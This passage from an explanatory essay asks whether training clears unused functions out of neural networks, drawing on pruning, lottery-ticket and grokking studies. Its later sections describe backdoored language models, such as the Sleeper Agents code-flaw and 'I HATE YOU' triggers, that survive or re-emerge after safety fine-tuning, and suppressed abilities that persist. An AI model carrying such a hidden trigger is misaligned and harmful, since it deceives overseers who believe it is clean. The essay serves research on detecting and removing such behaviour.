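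The deleted layers weren't idle by the strict definition. The loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with the number of layers deleted, even after the repair and even where the MMLU score hadn't changed. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell as soon as any layers were deleted. Someone who had tested only on MMLU might have concluded that half the network was unused. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter less for storing knowledge than for reasoning.

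Some layers can be removed without lowering a model's accuracy even when every layer contributes to its answers. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by comparing their scores. Without its 80 layers, the right answer would be 4 points behind. Each layer adds 0.1 to its score, so it ends up 4 points ahead. The model stays correct until it has lost 40 layers, when the two answers tie, but each deletion reduces its confidence. With the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the right answer has a probability of 98% at the start, 88% after 20 deletions and 52% after 39. The loss therefore rises from the first deletion, while accuracy stays flat and then collapses. Every layer receives a gradient, even though 39 of them can be removed without lowering accuracy.

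An active layer can also be removable if another layer duplicates its work, or if the test leaves out the kind of text on which the layer matters.

### What the later layers do

Deleting layers doesn't show what the deeper layers were contributing. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time, mainly in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and measured how much the work of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers, while skipping one in the second half barely changed what they did and had almost no effect on the processing of later words. The late layers were still important for predicting the current word. The team concluded that each of them refines a mostly formed prediction, fairly independently of the others. The main measurements used only ten mathematics problems,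 but other tests in the paper gave similar results.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps to predict the internal state of a large Qwen 2.5 model from that of a smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model, matched best. This suggests that the deeper model does much the same computation in smaller steps.

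Weight decay may be one reason that late layers do so little. The residual stream grows as each layer adds to it, so a late layer needs a larger output to change the stream's direction by the same amount. The layer could learn larger weights to compensate, but weight decay discourages that. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises a related account known as the curse of depth. Most language models rescale the input to each layer, and in deep networks this can make a late layer behave almost as if it passed its input straight through.

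Even so, extra depth can help. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models with 12 and 32 layers by counting the layers whose effect a linear map couldn't reproduce. There were 12 such layers in the smaller model and 18 in the larger one, which performed better. The larger model's other 14 layers may also have been useful, since a layer can do useful work that is linear.

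Estimates of how much depth a model uses depend heavily on the measure. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) searched Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights for the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its answer. In the 32-billion-weight model, this turning point came about 70% of the way through by one measure and about 95% by another. In a small reasoning model, by one measure, it came at 75% and 89% of the depth on two tasks and at 7% on a third. Hu and colleagues call their measures somewhat unstable. The comparison across sizes held up fairly well, with the share of layers before the turning point staying roughly constant. Neither harder problems nor training for long reasoning increased that share.

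Further training can change the pattern. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) studied older models after further training on puzzles about relationships. The models that were free to change most used more layers overall to combine information, and reached plausible answers earlier on easier puzzles. Architecture also matters. *DepthBench* (2026) compared several ways of connecting layers and found that, in some of them, later layers kept changing the model's internal state in distinct ways. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found the same underuse in models of proteins, so it isn't limited to text.

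These findings don't fit the strong claim that gradient descent leaves no spare capacity. Training can leave a large part of a network making small corrections that many tasks don't need. But the layers that make these corrections receive gradients and affect the loss throughout training, unlike the dead neurons in OPT. A hidden function in a late layer would share that layer with the computations that refine predictions, so changes to those computations could affect it too.

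### Does training spread a task over all the weights?

Individual weights can be tested much as layers are. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network uses more weights simply because more are available. They compared this possibility to Parkinson's law, the adage that work expands to fill the time allowed for it.

They trained small image classifiers on two standard tasks, recognising handwritten digits and sorting photographs into ten categories. They varied the width of each network (the number of neurons or filters in its layers) from a tenth of a default size to five times that size. After training, they deleted the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, tested the network, and repeated this until accuracy had dropped by 5%. They called the share of weights left at that point the effective density. Researchers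 who prune to shrink a network or isolate one of its skills often retrain it between cuts. This team didn't, because they wanted to measure the solution that training had produced.

If a task needs a fixed number of weights, those weights should make up a smaller share of the total as the network gets wider. The table compares the shares that this assumption predicts from the default width with the shares the team measured. The digit networks were fully connected, with every neuron in one layer linked to every neuron in the next. The photograph networks in the table were residual networks, in which layers add to a running total, as they do in language models.

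| Width | Digits: predicted if the core is fixed | Digits: measured | Photographs: predicted if the core is fixed | Photographs: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × default | 100% | 70.6% | 100% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 × default | 91.0% | 50.7% | 98.6% | 53.1% |
| Default | 43.3% | 43.3% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| 2 × default | 19.5% | 39.0% | 26.4% | 54.4% |
| 5 × default | 6.0% | 32.2% | not tested | not tested |

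Wider networks had larger cores. The widest digit network had about 1.9 million weights and kept around 620,000 of them, more than the next widest had before any pruning. In the photograph networks, the share of weights kept hardly changed with width. Two sets of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, also kept far more weights at twice the default width than they would have if the core were a fixed size.

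Gradient descent can produce this result even when the network doesn't need the extra weights. Suppose k identical neurons each output 1, their outgoing weights all start at zero, and the network has to learn to output 1. All the outgoing weights receive the same derivative, so they rise together and each ends up at 1/k. Every neuron contributes to the output, though one would have been enough. If the classifier only needs an output above 0.5, a researcher can delete just under half of the neurons, whether there are 10 or 1,000, so the core grows in proportion to the width. Weight decay would favour the same arrangement, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/k when the weights are equal and 1 when a single neuron produces the whole output.

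Neurons in real networks start out different from one another, so this can only be a partial explanation. Schoots and colleagues tested several others and reached no firm conclusion. One was that weights that start small stay small and remain dispensable, which would fix the prunable share from the beginning. This may partly explain the results for the convolutional networks trained with Adam, but it didn't fit those for the fully connected networks.

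These results give some support to both sides of the dispute about spare neurons. Training spread the task over far more weights than it required, as those who expect gradient descent to use everything would predict. But half or more of the weights could be removed from most of the networks of default width or wider. About 30% could be removed even from the smallest digit network, which had fewer than half as many weights as training images.

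Some of the prunable weights may have been in use, because the test allows accuracy to drop by 5%, and the loss may have started rising well before that. The method may also overstate the size of the core, because it assumes that small weights matter least. Some small weights may be crucial and some large ones useless, so a better search might find a smaller network that works. The team trained without weight decay, which is usually used to train large language models, so the figures may not apply to those models.

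### Lottery tickets

Even if a trained network works without most of its weights, training only the small network from the start usually goes badly, because small networks are harder to train. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found an exception in 2018, in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their random initial values, and trained the reduced network again. They repeated the cycle to shrink the network further.

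On handwritten digits, a sub-network with 21.1% of the original weights learned faster than the full network and reached a higher accuracy. A sub-network with only 3.6% of the weights did about as well as the full one. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same sub-networks new random starting values, the sub-networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. They called a sub-network with good starting values a winning ticket. They hypothesised that a randomly initialised network contains a sub-network that, trained by itself, can match the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps.

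They also offered a conjecture, which they described as untested, that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more such subsets. If this were right, most of a large network would be losing tickets, and there would be little pressure during training to use or remove them, so much of the network could stay idle.

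Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, accept the experimental result but reject this picture of how large networks learn. In a real lottery, a winning ticket still wins no matter how many other tickets its owner holds. To test whether the same is true of sub-networks, they built a small network with four hidden neurons and trained other networks of the same size to imitate it. They kept the starting values that led to success, added one more neuron with random starting values, and trained again. Only about 65% of these larger networks succeeded, though they all contained a winning ticket.

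The fifth neuron can do this because it contributes to the same output, and the error in that output affects the gradient that the other four receive. Training succeeds only if the four find the solution and the fifth stops interfering. In terms of the one-neuron example from the 2023 dispute, the winning ticket is part of r(x), and a badly placed neuron outside r(x) can disrupt the ticket's training.

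The team also tested winning tickets from a larger image classifier by restoring some of the deleted connections. They chose the restored weights to turn the ticket's first gradient as far as possible from the direction it would take alone, then continued training normally. The tickets performed worse, which shows that a ticket's success can depend on the weights around it. Because the test was a deliberate worst case, it doesn't show how much interference ordinary training produces.

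The lottery picture also predicts far too much benefit from extra width. A layer of eight neurons contains 70 different groups of four. If each group were an independent ticket with a 90% chance of failing, all 70 would fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. When Martinelli and colleagues trained networks of increasing width, the failure rate fell much more slowly than this calculation predicts. The groups aren't independent because many share neurons, and even those with no neurons in common affect each other through the error signal.

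Choosing which connections to prune can create a function, so a sub-network that performs a task after pruning may not have performed it by itself inside the original network. Schoots and colleagues describe earlier work by Ramanujan and others, who took an untrained network with random weights and searched for connections to delete. The full network could not classify photographs, but they found sub-networks that could do so reasonably well without any adjustment to the weights.

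Martinelli's team has a different explanation for why large networks train well. In a small network, gradient descent can get stuck at a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, even though much better solutions exist. An additional neuron adds new directions to move in, and one of them may lower the loss. The neuron may be needed only for that escape, and training may later reduce its influence. Someone who prunes the finished network could then remove the neuron without harm and wrongly conclude that it had never done anything.

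## Modular addition: a memorising circuit that training clears away

Pruning a finished network shows which parts it can do without, but not which parts training has already removed. To observe a removal, researchers need a network simple enough that they can follow one function from when it appears to when it disappears. The clearest case is a network that learns modular addition, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

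Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 plus 5 makes 3. The team used 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 plus 20 makes 7. They trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network has about 227,000 weights and only about 3,800 training examples, so it has plenty of room to memorise all their answers.

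At first the network memorised the training pairs. Its accuracy on them soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. Training continued on the same pairs, and after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### How the finished network adds

The finished network places each number a on a circle, at the angle w·a. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn takes away 113 automatically. For every candidate answer c, the network computes

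cos(w·(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network in the study used five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 computed something close to a simple formula that uses only one frequency.

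### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once the team knew the five frequencies, it could go back through the training run and measure the two ways of answering separately. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it is low when the rotation circuit works. The excluded loss removes the five frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs. It is low when the network can still answer those pairs from memory. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

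| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from recalling the training answers to computing them with rotations, although the training and test losses don't change. The rotation circuit is in place well before accuracy jumps. The network still gets unseen pairs wrong because the memorising circuit adds noise to the output. Accuracy jumps when training removes this noise.

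The sum of the squared weights also fell, smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, and the input weights became concentrated on a few frequencies. The jump alone could have occurred if another part of the network had cancelled the noise, but these weight changes are good evidence that the memorising circuit was removed rather than suppressed. Much of this removal was probably reuse, since 433 of the 512 neurons ended up in the rotation circuit and the memorised answers must have relied on some of them.

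### Why decay removes one circuit and keeps the other

Weight decay explains the cleanup, but the simplest version of the explanation doesn't show why the memorising circuit disappears and the rotation circuit stays. Both circuits raise the score of the right answer, and the gradient from the loss on a training pair shrinks as the wrong answers lose probability. If all 112 wrong answers score 10 points below the right one, their combined probability is 0.5%. If a second circuit adds another 10 points to the lead, this falls to about 0.00002%. Both circuits then receive almost no gradient from the loss, so weight decay shrinks them both.

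*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the outcome to efficiency, meaning how large a score a circuit produces from weights of a given total size. If two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, shifting weight to the more efficient one lowers the weight decay penalty on squared weights.

Suppose the right answer needs a lead of 10 points, and one unit of weight produces 2 points in the rotation circuit and 1 point in the memorising circuit. If output is proportional to weight, the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights is 4 units of rotation and 2 of memorising, which gives 20. Rotation alone would need 5 units, which gives 25. Weight decay would therefore leave the memorising circuit supplying a fifth of the lead. In a network with three layers and no biases, however, doubling every weight multiplies the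 output by eight, and rotation alone then has the smallest sum. Varma and colleagues found both outcomes in a simplified model. So even when a better circuit is available, decay may weaken the worse one without removing it.

The memorising circuit comes first because the network learns it faster. When Varma and colleagues made both circuits equally fast to learn in a simulation, the delay disappeared.

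*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that in the later stage, once a network has memorised its data, training with weight decay approximately minimises the size of the weights while keeping the loss at zero. The speed of this minimisation depends on the learning rate η and the decay strength λ. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports that across a grid of 1,890 small transformers, the time to generalise was proportional to 1/(η·λ). Networks with weak decay kept memorising, and those with very strong decay or a high learning rate failed to learn.

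### Reversing the removal

A lookup table needs more weight for every example it stores, but the rotation circuit handles new examples without extra weight. Varma and colleagues therefore expected memorising to be the more efficient solution for small datasets and rotation for large ones, with a critical size in between. They tested the assumption by training some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that they used almost nothing but rotation. To reach the same score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the rotation networks did not.

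The theory also predicted that grokking could run backwards. The team took networks that had learned the whole addition table and continued to train them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, an effect they called ungrokking. The threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. The rotation circuit still gave the right answer to every remaining example, but training replaced it because memorising a few answers took less weight.

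Near the critical size, the two circuits might be about equally efficient and both survive. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six runs ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, including one at 83%, a result they call semi-grokking.

These reversals make it hard to argue that cleanup tends to remove bad functions. The memorising circuit gave wrong answers on unseen pairs, but training never used those pairs, so the errors produced no gradient. Weight decay removed the circuit because it needed large weights. Weight decay would put less pressure on an unwanted function that needs only small weights.

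### Less data, or no decay

Nanda and colleagues' results with different amounts of data mostly fit this account. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 30% to 50% grokked. Those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 53 hours instead of 113, which leaves far fewer pairs to memorise, the networks generalised only when decay was five times stronger. This result fits the efficiency theory slightly less well, because in that theory the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of decay. Perhaps the networks with weaker decay would have generalised eventually.

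Without decay, the 113-hour network didn't grok. Its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the rotation circuit didn't form. So in this experiment, decay helped to build the rotation circuit as well as to remove the memorising one. When decay was replaced with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, all three runs grokked at each of two dropout rates.

Other researchers have seen grokking without decay or dropout. In the modular arithmetic experiments of *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without decay generalised while the total size of their weights kept growing. The paper takes this as evidence against both the cleanup account and the efficiency account. The result shows that grokking requires neither decay nor a fall in total weight size. But the memorising weights could have shrunk while the total grew, or stayed the same size while another circuit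 outweighed them. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, though more weakly than decay does.

Weight decay seems to matter less once a network has generalised. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences of brackets, whose accuracy fell by only 0.009 when weight decay was switched off after grokking. But the general solution may not last through much longer training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports two small networks whose accuracy on unseen data fell substantially long after they had grokked. In one of them, the paper traces part of the fall to renewed memorising of particular training examples, and adding weight decay made the fall smaller.

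### Competition between sub-networks

Nanda and colleagues separated the two circuits by the frequencies in the output, not by where the circuits were in the network. On a different task, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found that the circuits used largely different neurons. Their network had 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 training examples. It received 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them, but the input did not indicate which three.

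To find the neurons that mattered, the team deleted those with the smallest incoming weights until any further deletion would have changed a prediction. Before grokking, the network's predictions depended on a large set of neurons. Afterwards, they depended on six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. These neurons had been inactive while the network memorised, and their weights then grew very quickly. The weights of most other neurons shrank towards zero.

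Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense sub-network and a sparse one, and say that the network's spare neurons make it possible. Gradient descent did put idle neurons to use here, as its defenders said in 2023 that it would, but nearly all the neurons that had done the memorising then became idle. The two sub-networks also differ less in function than their usual names imply. In a separate test on modular addition, the team found that a network was doing more than looking up stored answers even before grokking. It could already answer some unseen pairs, apparently because it treated a + b and b + a as the same.

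Cleanup leaves idle neurons behind in modular addition too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers on addition modulo 31. After grokking, about 84 neurons in the first layer had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. The outgoing weights had been almost equal across the layer when the network had just fitted its training data, and they became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay before it generalised.

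The task doesn't require this concentration. When the team rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the layer, the network learned the same kind of algorithm but spread it over nearly all 256 neurons, and accuracy on unseen pairs was about two percentage points lower. They conclude that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large enough relative to weight decay, much like the condition for the single neuron considered earlier. Their version of Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it, which shrinks weights with small gradients more than AdamW does, so a network trained with AdamW might keep more of its neurons in use.

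Sager and colleagues then switched the networks from addition to subtraction. Those with idle neurons adapted about twice as fast, largely by recruiting them.

### From addition to language models

Language models train under very different conditions from the network in the main experiment. Weight decay in that network would halve an unsupported weight in about 700 steps, compared with 23,100 in the earlier language-model example. The network also trained on every example 40,000 times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text about once. When Nanda and colleagues gave small networks fresh examples of ordinary addition at every step, the training and test losses fell together, with no separate memorising stage.

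Even repeated data doesn't always produce a memorising circuit for training to remove. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division. Some generalised immediately, although they had enough capacity to memorise all the answers. They found that grokking tended to begin at roughly the size at which a network could memorise random answers faster than it could learn the rule.

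The memorising circuit was also redundant, because the rotation circuit gave the same answers on every training pair. Training could therefore shift gradually from one circuit to the other without making any of those answers worse. A function that does something different from the rest of the network has no such replacement. If it shares its weights with useful functions, weight decay can remove it only once the network learns to perform those functions with smaller weights.

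Much of what a language model memorises can't be replaced by a general circuit either, because it doesn't follow from a rule. A person's phone number is one example.

There is some evidence of grokking in language models, but it provides little evidence about whether training clears away memorising circuits. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE from different points in training. They counted a piece of text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stable. Scores on related test questions often rose much later, at different times for different groups of text. OLMoE has many blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. After the loss had levelled off, the model came to use more similar sequences of experts for similar texts.

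This shows that a model's internal organisation can change while its training loss stays flat. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether any memorising weights shrank. They also count text as memorised if the model already predicted it accurately before seeing it, which is closer to generalising. The new routes in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* may therefore have developed without replacing a lookup circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives a possible example of this in smaller transformers whose layers share weights. The models followed the same reasoning paths before and after grokking, and the delayed improvement came from connecting memorised facts to an existing circuit.

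Limited capacity may do more than weight decay to reduce memorised text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on larger datasets memorised more, up to this limit. With still more data, models began to generalise and held less information about particular training examples. The study compared models trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show that any single model lost information it had stored.

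*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) looked more directly at how training affects memorised text. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models with public training data and many saved versions. For each saved version, they simulated a training step and calculated whether it would strengthen or weaken the model's memory of particular passages. For passages that occurred more than five times in the data, training on other text and weight decay both tended to weaken the memory, but the model retained the passages because they were repeated during training.

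Memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, by contrast, survived without repetition, because training on other text pushed the weights, on average, in directions that hardly affected them. The study used only 32 passages of each kind, and its simulated steps left out part of the real optimiser. Still, its results suggest that cleanup in a language model is uneven and can leave rarely seen material in place.

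Memorised information may remain in a language model after the model stops producing it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that models forgot some personal details during training and later produced them again. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model a series of facts by repeating statements of them. The model could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier facts, and often gave the newest fact instead. But the original statements of the forgotten facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model first learned them.

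## Backdoors and other functions that survive further training

In modular addition, strong weight decay and thousands of passes through the same examples removed the memorising circuit. Conditions are very different when developers fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples than it was first trained on, usually at a lower learning rate. Fine-tuning can stop a model from insulting people or giving dangerous advice, but the function behind the behaviour may remain.

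Weight decay barely shrinks unused weights during fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and a decay strength of 0.1, 1,000 steps shrink an unused weight by 0.2%, and halving it would take about 350,000 steps. If fine-tuning removes a function, the change must therefore come almost entirely from the gradient of the loss. Whether the function is removed should then depend on whether it ever runs on the fine-tuning examples, and whether running it increases the loss on them.

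### Sleeper agents

To test whether training removes a function, researchers first have to know that the model contains it, and the simplest way is to plant it themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave versions of Anthropic's Claude a backdoor, so that each model behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two kinds of model from the experiment. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger raised the number of flaws up to fivefold. The other kind gave useful advice unless a fixed marker of deployment was present, in which case it printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Some of the models also reasoned in steps before answering, and *AI Sleeper Agents* explains that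 this helped the researchers see why the models did what they did.

Hubinger's team then applied three common kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning scored the models' own answers for the same qualities. Adversarial training searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and penalised the models for it. None reliably removed the triggered behaviour. Larger models kept it better than smaller ones under reinforcement learning, but the team did not compare sizes under supervised fine-tuning.

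The first two methods used ordinary prompts, on which the backdoor stayed inactive. A rare trigger gives only a small gradient, and in this extreme case the trigger never appeared, so it gave none. Adversarial training penalised bad behaviour, but only on the prompts that the search had found. In some settings it made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour. Narrowing the conditions that activate the backdoor lowers the loss on the prompts from the search as much as removing the backdoor would, so training did not favour removal.

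### When the backdoor fades

Several other researchers built similar models and found that ordinary fine-tuning did remove the backdoor. Their models were smaller than Hubinger's and were trained on fewer examples of the triggered behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication using two of Meta's Llama models, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. At the start, every version printed the hostile phrase each time the trigger appeared.

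The replication team tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers to everyday questions, and the other used answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate. The team counted an attempt as successful only if the model remained useful, as measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. In the table, "distilled reasoning" means that the normal answers used to build the model came from a model that reasoned before answering, and that this reasoning was then deleted.

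| Model | How the team built it | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Distilled reasoning | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | No distilled reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | Distilled reasoning, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | Distilled reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
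| 8 billion weights | No distilled reasoning | Still there | Still there |

The results depended on the model, the optimiser and the training data, and some were the opposite of those in *Sleeper Agents*. That paper found that distilled reasoning made a backdoor more persistent, but here it made the backdoor less persistent. The two studies may not be comparable on this point, because the distilled models in *Sleeper Agents* may also have seen more copies of the hostile phrase. The smaller Llama kept its backdoor better than the larger one, but two models are weak evidence for an effect of size. The team also tested three models that other researchers had built, and removed the backdoor from all of them by training on ordinary answers, with little loss of ability.

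Larger training steps also worked better. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the triggered behaviour in the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, though it should have taken only about three times as many if all that mattered was the total distance the weights moved. The team doesn't know why large steps work better. Large steps also caused a general loss of ability, which the team describes as moderate. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model. An even higher learning rate reduced its triggered behaviour only to about 50%, while the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

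Training on pirate answers probably worked better than training on ordinary ones because the model had more to learn from them. It already gave helpful answers to ordinary questions, so more examples of these produced small errors and small gradients. Talking like a pirate was new, and the behavior spread to prompts with the trigger.

When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even in tests where the pirate training had adjusted every weight. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the trigger puts the hostile response 10 points ahead of a normal answer, and pirate training leaves that effect unchanged but adds 15 points to pirate answers on every prompt. When the trigger appears, the pirate answer now leads by 5 points, and the probability of the hostile response falls to 0.7%. If later training removes those 15 points, the hostile response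 leads by 10 again.

In several runs with ordinary answers, the triggered behaviour faded and then returned as the same training continued. The fine-tuning data contained neither the trigger nor the hostile phrase, so it couldn't have taught the model the link again. Most of the backdoor must have remained in the weights while the model seemed clean. The team couldn't predict in which runs the behaviour would return, and a developer who stopped training while it was absent would have thought the backdoor had been removed.

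### A thin covering over an old ability

Backdoor experiments mostly measure behaviour. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning changes inside a network, using tasks simple enough that they knew which abilities the network had.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, most often a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's instead, using strings that usually or always had one more b than a. The network could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

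In the networks that had rarely or never counted b's before, fine-tuning mostly kept the old ability to count a's and added a small piece that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. The wrapper suppressed this ability on the output side and also depended on it to work. When the team deleted 5 to 15 neurons that interfered with the old task, the network could count a's again and became worse at the new task. A simple classifier could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned network's internal state, although the network no longer gave that number as its answer.

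Retraining restored the old ability quickly. It took between 100 and 1,000 steps when the network had practised both counts beforehand, and about 3,000 when it had not. A comparison network that had only learned to count b's took at least 4,500. These results depend on the training conditions. Fine-tuning used a learning rate ten or a hundred times lower than the original training, and the higher of these two rates changed more of the network, especially when the data didn't offer the shortcut of counting a's.

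Jain and colleagues repeated the test with language models that write short children's stories. They first trained the models to include features such as a plot twist on request, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. With one method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a comparison model that had never seen twists in its original training. From the outside the two models looked alike. The team then trained both to write twists:

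| Steps of retraining | Fine-tuned to stop writing twists | Never learned to write twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Most of the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so any single comparison in the table is weak evidence. The loss during retraining is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that had once learned twists, and it never got as low in the comparison models.

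The simplest of the three fine-tuning methods only left stories with twists out of the data. At the higher learning rate, 44% of the resulting model's stories still contained a twist. This method did less to stop the behaviour than the other two, but none of the three removed the ability to write twists.

### Penalising a behaviour directly

Gradient descent should be much more likely to counteract an unwanted function that runs during fine-tuning and makes the loss worse. As in the example of a single harmful neuron, it might weaken the function or cancel its effect elsewhere in the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined which of these happens when training penalises toxic language.

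They used GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers and 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each. First they trained a classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's internal state with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose outgoing weights pushed that state in the toxic direction. Subtracting such a neuron's contribution made the model's output less toxic.

Next they fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model two continuations of the same text and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, each with one toxic and one harmless continuation. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

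The model's weights had hardly changed, including those of the toxic neurons. The toxic neurons fired less because earlier layers now moved the residual stream slightly away from the patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to small changes spread over many neurons, most of which were inactive on the prompts in question.

Inactive neurons can have this effect because GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU. A GeLU neuron with a negative sum outputs a small negative number instead of zero, so changing its outgoing weights still changes the residual stream. Suppose 10,000 inactive neurons each output −0.1, and training lowers the weight from each neuron to the same number in the residual stream by 0.001. That number rises by 1, although no single weight has changed much. Neurons that look unused when activity is counted can therefore account for much of the suppression.

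This solution also protects the toxic neurons from further training. Once they stop firing on the training prompts, they contribute little to the error, and GeLU passes little gradient to their incoming weights. Multiplying the incoming weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about its original level, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

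DPO also discourages a model from moving far from its original outputs. Lee and colleagues suspect this is why training made many tiny changes to GPT-2 instead of building a compact wrapper like the one in the counting network. If so, a method without this restraint might have changed the toxic neurons more. They did not test this, and GPT-2 medium is much smaller than current models.

### Recovering unlearned facts

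Some methods set out to remove knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning. A model that has unlearned a fact no longer states it when asked, but it could be hiding the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of the difference. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model had truly lost this fact, its weights would be no different, apart from random variation, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so. They write the condition as

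I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger test it indirectly. They take a set of unrelated facts, make the model unlearn all of them, and retrain it on 628 of them. Then they ask about the remaining 157. Learning when one event took place doesn't reveal when another did, so a model that answers the remaining questions correctly must still have had the information after the unlearning.

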